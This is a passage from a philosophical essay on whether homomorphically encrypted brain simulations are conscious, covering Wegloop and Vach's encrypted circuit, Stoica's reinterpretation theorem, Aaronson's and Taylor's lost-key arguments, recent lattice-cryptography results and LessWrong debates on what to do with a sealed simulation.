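Computational functionalists don't have to accept premise 1, because it is about behaviour. It implies that a giant look-up table that reproduced a person's behaviour would have that person's experiences. But changing the premise to "P carries out the same computation as the person's brain" doesn't solve the problem, since the encrypted run seems to carry out that computation on both inputs.

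The contradiction disappears if one run can produce more than one experience. Wegloop and Vach consider this possibility as a principle that a computation produces every experience we can interpret it as simulating. Under this principle, the encrypted run produces both the experience of hearing the question and the experience of watching the cat, and the two need not be the same.

Wegloop and Vach reject the escape because they think it would also give experiences to a shaking box of sand. Suppose P turns one string of n bits into another. We look for n yes/no facts about the grains that give the first string now and will give the second a moment later. With twenty facts to choose from, there are 184,756 ways to pick ten, but only 1,024 possible ten-bit strings. The ratio of choices to strings increases with n, so they calculate that a suitable set will turn up almost immediately. By this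 principle, the sand would then have whatever experience P produces, and so would an ordinary computer, along with countless others.

This is like Putnam's argument about the rock, with grains of sand in place of moments in time. We can pick the right grains only after seeing where they end up, and the same grains would give the wrong output for a different input. But we can choose the keys 3 and 5 before the machine starts, and they work at every gate for every input. A functionalist can accept the escape for encodings that meet Chalmers's conditions and still deny that the sand has any experiences.

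### Two computations side by side

The table of stored numbers suggests a simple explanation for the ambiguity. Dividing 15, 10, 6 and 16 by 15 leaves remainders of 0, 10, 6 and 1. Each remainder represents a pair of bits, one for each key. The nine stored numbers therefore hold eighteen bits, exactly enough for two nine-bit inputs, and every gate processes both bits of a pair.

We can check this by interfering with the machine. If we change the third number from 10 to 15, the third bit of the key-3 input changes from 1 to 0, and the key-5 input stays the same. The final number becomes −1,839,264,000. The key-3 answer changes from 1 to 0, while the key-5 calculation stays the same at every gate. If we instead change the second number from 6 to 15, only the key-5 calculation changes.

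In the encrypted run, we can change either calculation without affecting the other, so it seems right to say that the machine is running two computations. This isn't possible when we just exchange 0 and 1, because changing the up-counter also changes the down-counter. The encrypted run also meets Chalmers's strict condition under each key, because every simulated bit has its own stored number and the rules hold for all combinations of bits.

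Cryptographers deliberately pack several messages into one number. In *Batch Fully Homomorphic Encryption over the Integers*, Cheon, Coron and colleagues give each message its own secret prime and combine the messages with the Chinese remainder theorem, the general rule behind the table for 3 and 5. Adding or multiplying two packed numbers then adds or multiplies the corresponding messages separately. They used this method to run 531 encryptions in parallel with AES, a standard cipher. One of the 1978 proposals also used the theorem, but Kim, Lee and colleagues (2013) note in *CRT-based Fully Homomorphic Encryption over the Integers* that an attacker who knows a single message and its encrypted form can break that scheme.

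Wegloop and Vach point out that a simulated person could hold two video calls at once this way, in the number of steps one call normally takes. The program would include the simulated brain's state in each output and feed it back in as part of the next input. Each step would have to handle larger numbers, but each caller would have a complete conversation, so it would be hard to insist that the machine had simulated only one of the conversations.

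The machine also runs a third, unplanned calculation. The gate formulas also work for remainders on division by 2, so 2 is a key too. With that key, the list decodes to 100001000, and the final number is even, which correctly gives 0 for that input. No other prime works, because dividing by it leaves remainders other than 0 and 1 for some of the numbers. For example, the remainders on division by 7 start with 1, 6, 3, 2. In a simulated brain, the input under key 2 would probably be meaningless. So choosing what to encrypt isn't quite enough to determine what the machine computes, but under this scheme the stored numbers limit the possibilities to three.

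All three are runs of the same circuit. Shagrir shows that one machine can also run different circuits at once. One of his gates is an AND gate under both of his groupings of voltages, and another is an AND gate under the first grouping and an OR gate under the second. Alternating the two types gives four AND gates under the first grouping and AND, OR, AND, OR under the second.

Hemmo and Shenker (2022), in *The Multiple-Computations Theorem and the Physics of Singling Out a Computation*, call the result the "many-minds problem" when it is applied to brains. They accept that different parts of a brain can carry out different computations, but they think it is a serious problem if the whole brain carries out several, because each of us seems to have a single mind. They argue that we can't single out one computation by appealing to the system's surroundings, because that leads to an endless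 regress. They solve the problem by identifying each kind of mental state with a kind of physical state, which means giving up functionalism.

The two calculations in the encrypted run share all their parts, which is the kind of case that worries Hemmo and Shenker. But sharing parts doesn't seem to matter much if each calculation can change without the other. A screen that divides by 3 would show only the conversation about the name, but the machine would still have calculated the response to the cat. A functionalist can accept two experiences here without accepting that an ordinary brain also has two, because whether a brain contains a second, equally complex computation depends on how the brain works.

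### Stoica's coins

Stoica argues that ordinary computers are far more ambiguous than this, even without encryption. His theorem covers programs that keep their input in memory and run on a machine whose clock never returns to an earlier time. Runs with different inputs then never merge, and no run visits a state twice. A program with n bits of input has 2ⁿ possible runs, each a separate sequence of states.

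Suppose we swap the names of the states on two of these lines at every step. The renamed states still follow the machine's rule, because each one still leads to the next state on its line. We can therefore reinterpret the final state for either input as the final state for the other. We can also shuffle the names of the remaining lines freely, so there are at least (2ⁿ − 2)! such reinterpretations for each pair of inputs.

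Stoica's example is about two friends who want to divide six coins fairly. The coins are worth 5, 5, 5, 10, 10 and 25 cents. Let xⱼ be the value of coin j, and let wⱼ be +1 if the first friend gets it and −1 if the second does. A division is fair if the sum

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆x₆

is zero. There are 64 divisions, but the program checks only the one in which the first friend gets everything. It finds that s is 60, so this division is unfair, and it stops with 60 and six +1s in memory.

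To reinterpret this final state as the result for another division, let dⱼ be −1 for each coin that changes hands and +1 for the others. The new values are

s′ = s + Σⱼ (dⱼ − 1)wⱼxⱼ and w′ⱼ = dⱼwⱼ.

Suppose the first friend keeps a 5-cent coin and the 25-cent coin, and the other four go to the second friend. Each coin moved reduces the sum by twice its value, so s′ = 60 − 2 × (5 + 5 + 10 + 10) = 0. The decoder has found a fair division in the final state of a program that checked only an unfair one. The theorem guarantees at least 62! (about 3 × 10⁸⁵) reinterpretations for each pair of divisions.

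Stoica then imagines a server that checks divisions for clients, who encrypt their requests by flipping signs. Suppose 64 clients send 64 different divisions that all happen to look the same after encryption. The server does a single check, and each client decodes the result into the correct answer for their own division. According to Stoica, the server has carried out all 64 checks.

### Undoing the calculation and doing it again

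Stoica reports an obvious objection, which is that the decoder simply reverses the program, changes the input and runs the program again. His own mathematics shows this clearly. If U is the program's calculation, U⁻¹ is the same calculation in reverse, and S changes the signs, then the reinterpretation is

R = U S U⁻¹.

Read from right to left, the formula undoes the calculation, changes the division and repeats the calculation. Stoica accepts that the formula is equivalent to these three steps, but replies that his program doesn't carry them out separately, because it applies R directly to the final state.

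This is true, but it doesn't show which part of the procedure did the computation. To find s′, the decoder has to add up the values of all the coins that change hands, which takes about as much work as checking the new division from scratch. Stoica concedes something similar when he explains why he hasn't found a fast way to solve such problems. There are 2ⁿ possible divisions, and reading all the results takes time proportional to 2ⁿ because each needs its own transformation.

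Gentry's definition of homomorphic encryption has to exclude a very similar trick. A worker could return the encrypted data untouched, with a note saying which calculation to do, and the owner could decrypt the data and do the calculation herself. She would always get the right answer, but the worker would have done none of the calculation. Gentry therefore requires that decrypting a result takes no more work than decrypting a fresh input, however complicated the program is. Wegloop and Vach's scheme doesn't meet this requirement exactly, because its numbers keep growing, but its decoder still does a single division, whichever circuit the machine ran. Stoica's decoder, by contrast, has to contain the program's calculation in some form.

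The difference is much larger for more complicated programs. Stoica supposes that the server also runs an AI that adds a remark to each result, such as "Seven reminds me of Snow White". By his theorem, some key turns the final state into one in which the AI thought of a different number and made a different remark. He concludes that a computer can't think of a number unambiguously, and that a key could even make an AI trained on our world's history look as if it had learned the history of the Star Wars universe. But he admits that such keys would be enormous and very hard to compute. Using the general formula for them again means running the whole server backwards, changing the input and running it forwards, so the new remark comes from the simulation inside the decoder. By Aaronson's waterfall test, the server contributed almost nothing to the new remark.

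Stoica has a better reply than the one about applying R directly. The renaming works at every step and for every possible input, so it passes the counterfactual test that the rock failed. But it fails Chalmers's requirement that each component of the computation have its own region. The new sum s′ depends on the old sum and on who has each of the coins that change hands, so no single part of the memory holds it. The theorem treats each complete state as a point without internal structure on a line, and 64 lines of the same length are interchangeable. This gives functionalists another reason to care about the structure within states.

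### Could a brain have this ambiguity?

Stoica extends the theorem to analogue and quantum systems, and then to brains, which keep memories and don't return to earlier states. He thinks this means either that any physical system that implements a mind implements many contradictory minds at once, or that neither consciousness nor thinking is a computation.

Stoica rejects the first option with an argument that readers are meant to apply to their own minds. If your mind were a computation, your brain would also implement a huge number of other minds. A few of them would have a fairly consistent view of the world. Far more would hold contradictory beliefs, such as that they lived on the tenth floor of a one-storey house or that their father was their daughter, and most would be pure noise. Stoica argues that each of these minds is equally likely to be yours, because the theorem lets us exchange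 any two of them. You would then have to be extraordinarily lucky to find your own beliefs consistent.

Let H be the hypothesis that the mind is a computation, and let C be the observation that your beliefs are consistent. Stoica takes P(C | not H) to be 1, because a mind that isn't a computation would get its information from the real world. By Bayes' rule,

P(H | C) = P(C | H) × P(H) / (P(C | H) × P(H) + P(not H)).

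If you start out 99% confident of H, and P(C | H) is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, your probability for H falls to about 10⁻⁹⁸, so you should become almost certain that your mind isn't a computation.

One objection is that natural selection would have eliminated very inconsistent minds. Stoica answers that only the organism has to survive, and the alternative minds survive with it. Another objection is that only a sensible mind could follow the argument. He answers that many of the alternative minds would remember reading his article and be confused about everything else. He doesn't think other people's reports can help, because we communicate with them through an interface that reaches only their consistent minds.

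The calculation is correct, but its tiny value for P(C | H) rests on the assumption that every reinterpretation is a mind and that all are equally likely to be yours. This is like counting every arrangement of Egan's dust equally. The lines of states are symmetric only if we ignore how each state is made up of parts, so their symmetry doesn't justify the assumption. A functionalist who requires the parts of a brain to match the parts of the computation excludes nearly all the confused minds. P(C | H) could then be close to 1, and the observation would provide little evidence for or against H. So the argument works against the view that a mind is a computation under any reinterpretation at all, but Chalmers and most other functionalists already reject that view.

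Stoica also accepts that a consistent simulated person could go through the same reasoning and wrongly conclude that they weren't a computation, which he calls a false positive. The argument is even weaker for the encrypted run. If the circuit simulated a person, there would be three readings to count, two of them sensible, so a person in either of those two would have no reason to be surprised.

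## An encrypted simulation whose key is lost

Anyone could find the keys 3 and 5 by trying small numbers. With a well-designed scheme, that search would take longer than the universe has existed. If the owner loses the key, the machine runs a simulation that nobody can read. Aaronson described such a case in his 2014 talk on experience in quantum computers, and credited it to his former student Andy Drucker. A computer simulates your brain under homomorphic encryption, and the only copy of the key is in another galaxy. To everyone in our galaxy, the machine appears to turn random strings into other random strings. Is it producing your consciousness?

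A puzzle from the forum LessWrong helps to show why this is harder than the case of an unreadable disk. asr, in *An ethical puzzle about brain emulation*, describes five things someone might do to a man called John Smith:

1. Torture him, then restore his brain and body so that no trace remains.
2. Simulate his brain being tortured for ten seconds.
3. Store every step of that simulation and load the steps back into memory one by one.
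4. Do the same with steps encrypted under a short key, and lose the key.
5. Do the same with a one-time pad.

asr thinks the first case is clearly wrong and the last can't matter morally because it only writes random bytes to memory, but finds no convincing place to draw a line between them. Functionalists who think experience needs a process can draw the line after the second case, because the last three are replays. They can't use that distinction in Drucker's case, where the machine computes every state from the one before. One commenter who sees no consciousness in a replay admits to "some real uncertainty" about a homomorphically encrypted version of the second case.

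### Experience and irreversible records

Aaronson explores a view on which Drucker's machine has no experience. On this view, a conscious system must keep amplifying microscopic fluctuations into large-scale records that nobody can undo, a condition that also excluded the lookup table.

A Geiger counter does this too, so he needs a further distinction. The counter has what he calls a "clean digital abstraction layer", a simplified description that predicts its behaviour very well and that an outsider can obtain without destroying the counter. This description treats quantum events as random input from the environment. Ordinary computers also have such a layer, but brains may not. If they don't, nobody could be confident that a copy of a brain would behave like the original, even statistically.

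An ordinary computer would therefore have no experience, whether or not the simulation was encrypted. If engineers instead made the fluctuations part of the simulation's workings, Aaronson thinks the encryption might fail, because the fluctuations would be "in the clear" and would leak information.

The proposal seems to permit torturing a machine that begs for its life. Aaronson answers that if everything a machine does is reversible, we can restore it from a backup or run it backwards, so it is unclear what killing it would mean. This answer works better for killing than for torture, because the torturer in asr's first case also restores John Smith perfectly, and that does not make the torture acceptable.

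People at the talk also objected that if the solar system were inside a boundary that sent back everything that reached it, every record would eventually come undone, so by Aaronson's condition none of us would be conscious. He replies that our universe doesn't seem to be like that, because light carries traces of our actions too far away for anyone ever to recover them. He accepts that we might have to look billions of years ahead to be certain whether a system meets his condition now. It is hard to believe that whether someone is in pain today depends on what happens to light in the distant future.

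### Moving the key, then destroying it

In *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications* (2025), Jessica Taylor, writing as jessicata, argues that the encrypted simulation is probably conscious. She focuses mainly on what a mind believes rather than how colours look to it. She assumes that a digital computer can be conscious, then addresses the key in three steps.

At first the key is next to the computer, so the encryption hides nothing in practice and works like one more layer of software between a program and its hardware. Taylor imagines a company that encrypts its simulated workers to get their work without anyone having to experience doing it. The work might include papers about consciousness, which the company decrypts and reads. She thinks it would be dubious to claim that no consciousness was involved in writing them.

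Someone could move the key away from the computer, a centimetre at a time, until it is a light year away. If the experience stopped suddenly, a single centimetre would have ended it, and moving the key back would presumably restore it. If the experience faded gradually, nothing in the mind's behaviour would show the change.

Finally, suppose someone destroys the key. If this ended the experience, the experience would depend on an event a light year away that the mind cannot observe. Someone might also guess the key later, and it would be strange if the consciousness stopped when the key was destroyed and resumed when someone guessed it.

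Chalmers's definition of implementation supports all three steps. It requires that a suitable mapping from physical states to formal ones exist, whether or not anyone has a copy of it. So a run that meets his strict condition, as the one with keys 3 and 5 did, still meets it after the key is lost.

### Three ways out

Suppose the simulated person believes there is a wall behind her. A physicist who knew the exact state of the computer couldn't work out that she believes this in any reasonable time, because the encryption is designed to prevent it. Taylor concludes that a mind can know things that nobody could efficiently work out from the physics. "Efficiently" means in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, on the most powerful computers physics allows, which are probably quantum computers.

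She states this with three sets: P for the possible physical states of the universe, M for its possible mental states, and R for the possible states of reality as a whole, which may include more than physics. A function f takes each state of reality to a physical state, and g takes it to a mental state. Taylor assumes that each physical state goes with exactly one mental state, so there is also a function h from P to M, with

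h(f(r)) = g(r) for every r in R.

The encrypted mind implies that no efficient procedure computes h. Taylor then asks whether one computes g, and finds three possibilities.

One possibility is that no efficient procedure computes g either, even for someone who knows everything real and can use all the computing power there is. She calls this mind exceeding reality. Another is that reality can compute more than physics can. We could use a quantum computer to break the codes of creatures living in a simple simulated world, and whatever underlies our universe might have a similar advantage over us. The last possibility is that reality contains more information than physics does. The person's belief about the wall would then be a separate fact that a description of the computer's particles leaves out.

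Taylor finds the first possibility the least intuitive. She thinks the second has the fewest conceptual problems, though it raises the question of why we find ourselves in a universe with only quantum computing. She accepts that the second or the third is probably true, in which case strict physicalism is false.

Different opponents leave the argument at different points.

| Claim | Who rejects it |
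|---|---|
| Physics has an ideal complete form, minds exist, and both are aspects of one reality | Radical sceptics about physics, and people who deny that there are mental states |
| Each physical state goes with exactly one mental state | Dualists who think that minds act on matter from outside physics |
| A digital computer can be conscious | People who think experience needs living tissue, or that brains do what no computer can |
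| Homomorphic encryption can resist every physically possible computer | People who expect a fast attack on every scheme |
| An encrypted simulation is conscious if the key is nearby | Functionalists who accept conscious computers but not this extra layer |
| Moving the key changes nothing | People who think the distance to the key matters |
| Destroying the key changes nothing | People who think experience can depend directly on distant events |
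| The mind knows things that nobody could efficiently work out from the physics | People who think experience can depend directly on the distant past, when the key existed |

Searle and Lerchner leave at the third row, and so does anyone who adopts Aaronson's condition.

### Hidden or not there

In a comment under Taylor's post, J Bostock calls the first possibility the most intuitive, seeing no reason why knowing a brain's physical state should make it possible to compute the brain's contents efficiently. This seems right, and it makes the first possibility much less strange than the phrase "mind exceeds reality" suggests. Physicalists hold that the physical facts fix the mental ones, but they needn't hold that anyone could quickly work out the mental facts from the physical ones. Similarly, if someone multiplies two enormous primes, writes down the product and forgets the primes, the product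 still has exactly those two prime factors, however long it would take to find them.

Taylor could answer that nobody experiences the primes, whereas the simulated person does experience her surroundings. Taylor suspects that this experience would require an extra computation, and can't see where in reality it could take place. But the encrypted run already does everything the person needs, updating her encrypted beliefs gate by gate without ever decrypting them. An outsider would have to do the hard calculation to put those beliefs into English, but the person's experience doesn't depend on it. Taylor also suggests that the person might know the key. In any realistic case, though, she would know it because someone who had the key included it in the simulation, which is easy.

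For any particular lost key, there is a short, fast program that reads the simulation, because the program can have that key built in. But if the encryption works, no single fast program can read every simulation encrypted this way.

asr's last two cases show the difference between a reading that is hard to find and one that isn't fixed at all. As a rough estimate, asr allows one byte for each of the brain's 120 trillion synapses, so a single step of the simulation takes about 10¹⁵ bits. That is far more data than is needed to rule out wrong keys when the key is short, so almost certainly only the right key produces a plausible brain. A one-time pad allows every reading of the same length, so some key turns the same bytes into John Smith in agony and another turns them into John Smith at a picnic. No practical observer could tell the two cases apart.

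One commenter writes of the short key, "The complexity of the key just hides the fact." Another thinks that deleting the key deletes part of the mind, because the mind's information is divided between the key and the data, but concedes that nothing is lost if only one key gives a mind, since a search through all the keys would find it. Searching all 2²⁵⁶ possible 256-bit keys at a billion billion keys a second would take more than 10⁵¹ years. If the simulation uses Gentry's method of removing noise, the computer also holds an encrypted copy of the key, which would let a searcher recognise the right one.

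Another comment in the same thread proposes a homomorphic key as long as the whole simulated state, so that every possible world has a key that reveals it. A modest amount of computing would then produce either an astronomical number of experiences or none. But each key would have to give the right result at every gate, not just turn one stored state into something sensible. In Wegloop and Vach's circuit, only three primes gave the right result at every gate.

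Adele Lopez, another of Taylor's commenters, would use the complexity of the mapping to choose between readings. By this standard, losing the key matters little. The key adds at most its own length to the decoder, and a program that tries every key until an orderly brain appears doesn't need to contain it. The encrypted mind would get almost no weight only if the measure also penalised slow decoders. Penalising them would repeat the mistake about the paralysed patient, whose pain didn't depend on how easily her doctors could interpret her signals.

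### Is the encryption strong enough?

Taylor's argument depends on homomorphic encryption that quantum computers can't break efficiently. When she wrote in October 2025, nobody had proved that such encryption was possible, but cryptographers generally believed it could be built using lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Some lattices have extra algebraic structure that makes calculations faster. *Build A Computer Out Of Polynomials* (Mui, 2025) describes homomorphic encryption in which each encrypted value is a pair of polynomials. Schemes of this kind typically rely on structured lattices.

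In November 2026, the AI company Anthropic released a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by CIRG, a group that reviews cryptographic incidents, gives the algorithm's running time for the simplest structured problems as n^(O(log n)), where n is the size of the structured part. If the exponent were exactly log₂ n, a problem with n = 1,024 would take 2¹⁰⁰ steps, whereas an exponential algorithm might take 2¹⁰²⁴. The actual algorithm is much slower than the 2¹⁰⁰ figure suggests, and breaking even the smallest versions of the current US standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Ryan's *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) explains that the advantage appears only when n is extremely large, while the standards use 256, 512 or 1,024.

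Attacks by ordinary computers have also improved. OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that certain logic problems take exponential time, and this led to slightly faster attacks on structured lattices. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) derives an attack that takes time 2^(O(N/√log N)), where N measures the size of the problem. The cryptographer Nigel Smart produced this exposition by prompting ChatGPT. When N is a million, √log N is only about four, so the saving in the exponent is modest. The exposition does not claim that the attack is practical.

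None of this refutes Taylor's assumption, because neither running time is polynomial. But the assumption is safer for unstructured lattices than for structured ones. CIRG expects the attack on structured lattices to improve soon, while Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured ones, and CIRG considers Anthropic's other results meaningful evidence that unstructured lattices are secure. Cryptographers can build homomorphic encryption on unstructured lattices too, though it runs more slowly. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced weaknesses in other cryptography, which they described as unrelated to the lattice papers.

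A fast attack on every encryption scheme would remove Taylor's three-way choice but leave the experience unchanged. No machine changed when Anthropic found its algorithm, so an encrypted simulation that was in pain the day before was still in pain the day after. Someone who thinks that hard-to-decode experiences don't exist has to accept that whether a person is in pain depends on an open question in complexity theory.

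### What to do with a sealed simulation

Someone who finds such a machine running may have to decide its future without knowing whether it contains misery or happiness. Contributors to LessWrong have debated this problem using the example of a whole civilisation running under encryption.

One contributor would destroy the encrypted simulation and use the hardware for unencrypted simulations of good lives, which run far more efficiently. The same contributor argues that a sealed civilisation is probably bad, because a good one could have left a way in or published a proof of what it was doing. Suppose ten civilisations range in quality from 1 to 10, and outsiders assume that any silent one is average. The average is 5.5, so those from 6 to 10 do better by proving their quality. The average of the rest is then 3, so 4 and 5 reveal themselves too, and this continues until only the worst stays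 silent. This reasoning applies only if the civilisation chose to stay silent, so we can infer little from it about a simulation whose owner lost the key by accident.

A second contributor puts the people who already exist before those who might replace them, and points out that the inhabitants may never have agreed to live in a sealed world. This contributor makes an exception for suffering so terrible that it outweighs the inhabitants' right to decide for themselves, but nobody can tell whether the exception applies without the key. A third would leave the inhabitants alone unless they could consent, and warns that beings outside our universe could use the same reasoning to destroy us.

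Outsiders may be able to help the simulated minds without decrypting the simulation. In many schemes, anyone with a public key can encrypt new data, but only the secret key can decrypt it. Outsiders could therefore encrypt a caretaker program and run it together with the simulation. The caretaker could examine the simulated world and stop any torture, but its reports would be encrypted too, so the outsiders would never learn what it found. They would need to know how the simulation stores its data, and under some schemes they may not have enough information to encrypt anything new.

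One commenter on asr's puzzle thinks an encrypted world might be a good place to live because outsiders could not manipulate it. This would be true only if outsiders had no way to add encrypted data of their own, since a torturer could use the same method to get in.

For functionalists who think a static disk has no experience, a more cautious option is to save the current state and stop the machine. Any suffering would end at once, and if somebody restarted the run later, the inhabitants wouldn't notice the gap. But if the inhabitants were happy and nobody ever restarted the run, they would lose as much as if someone had wiped the disk.
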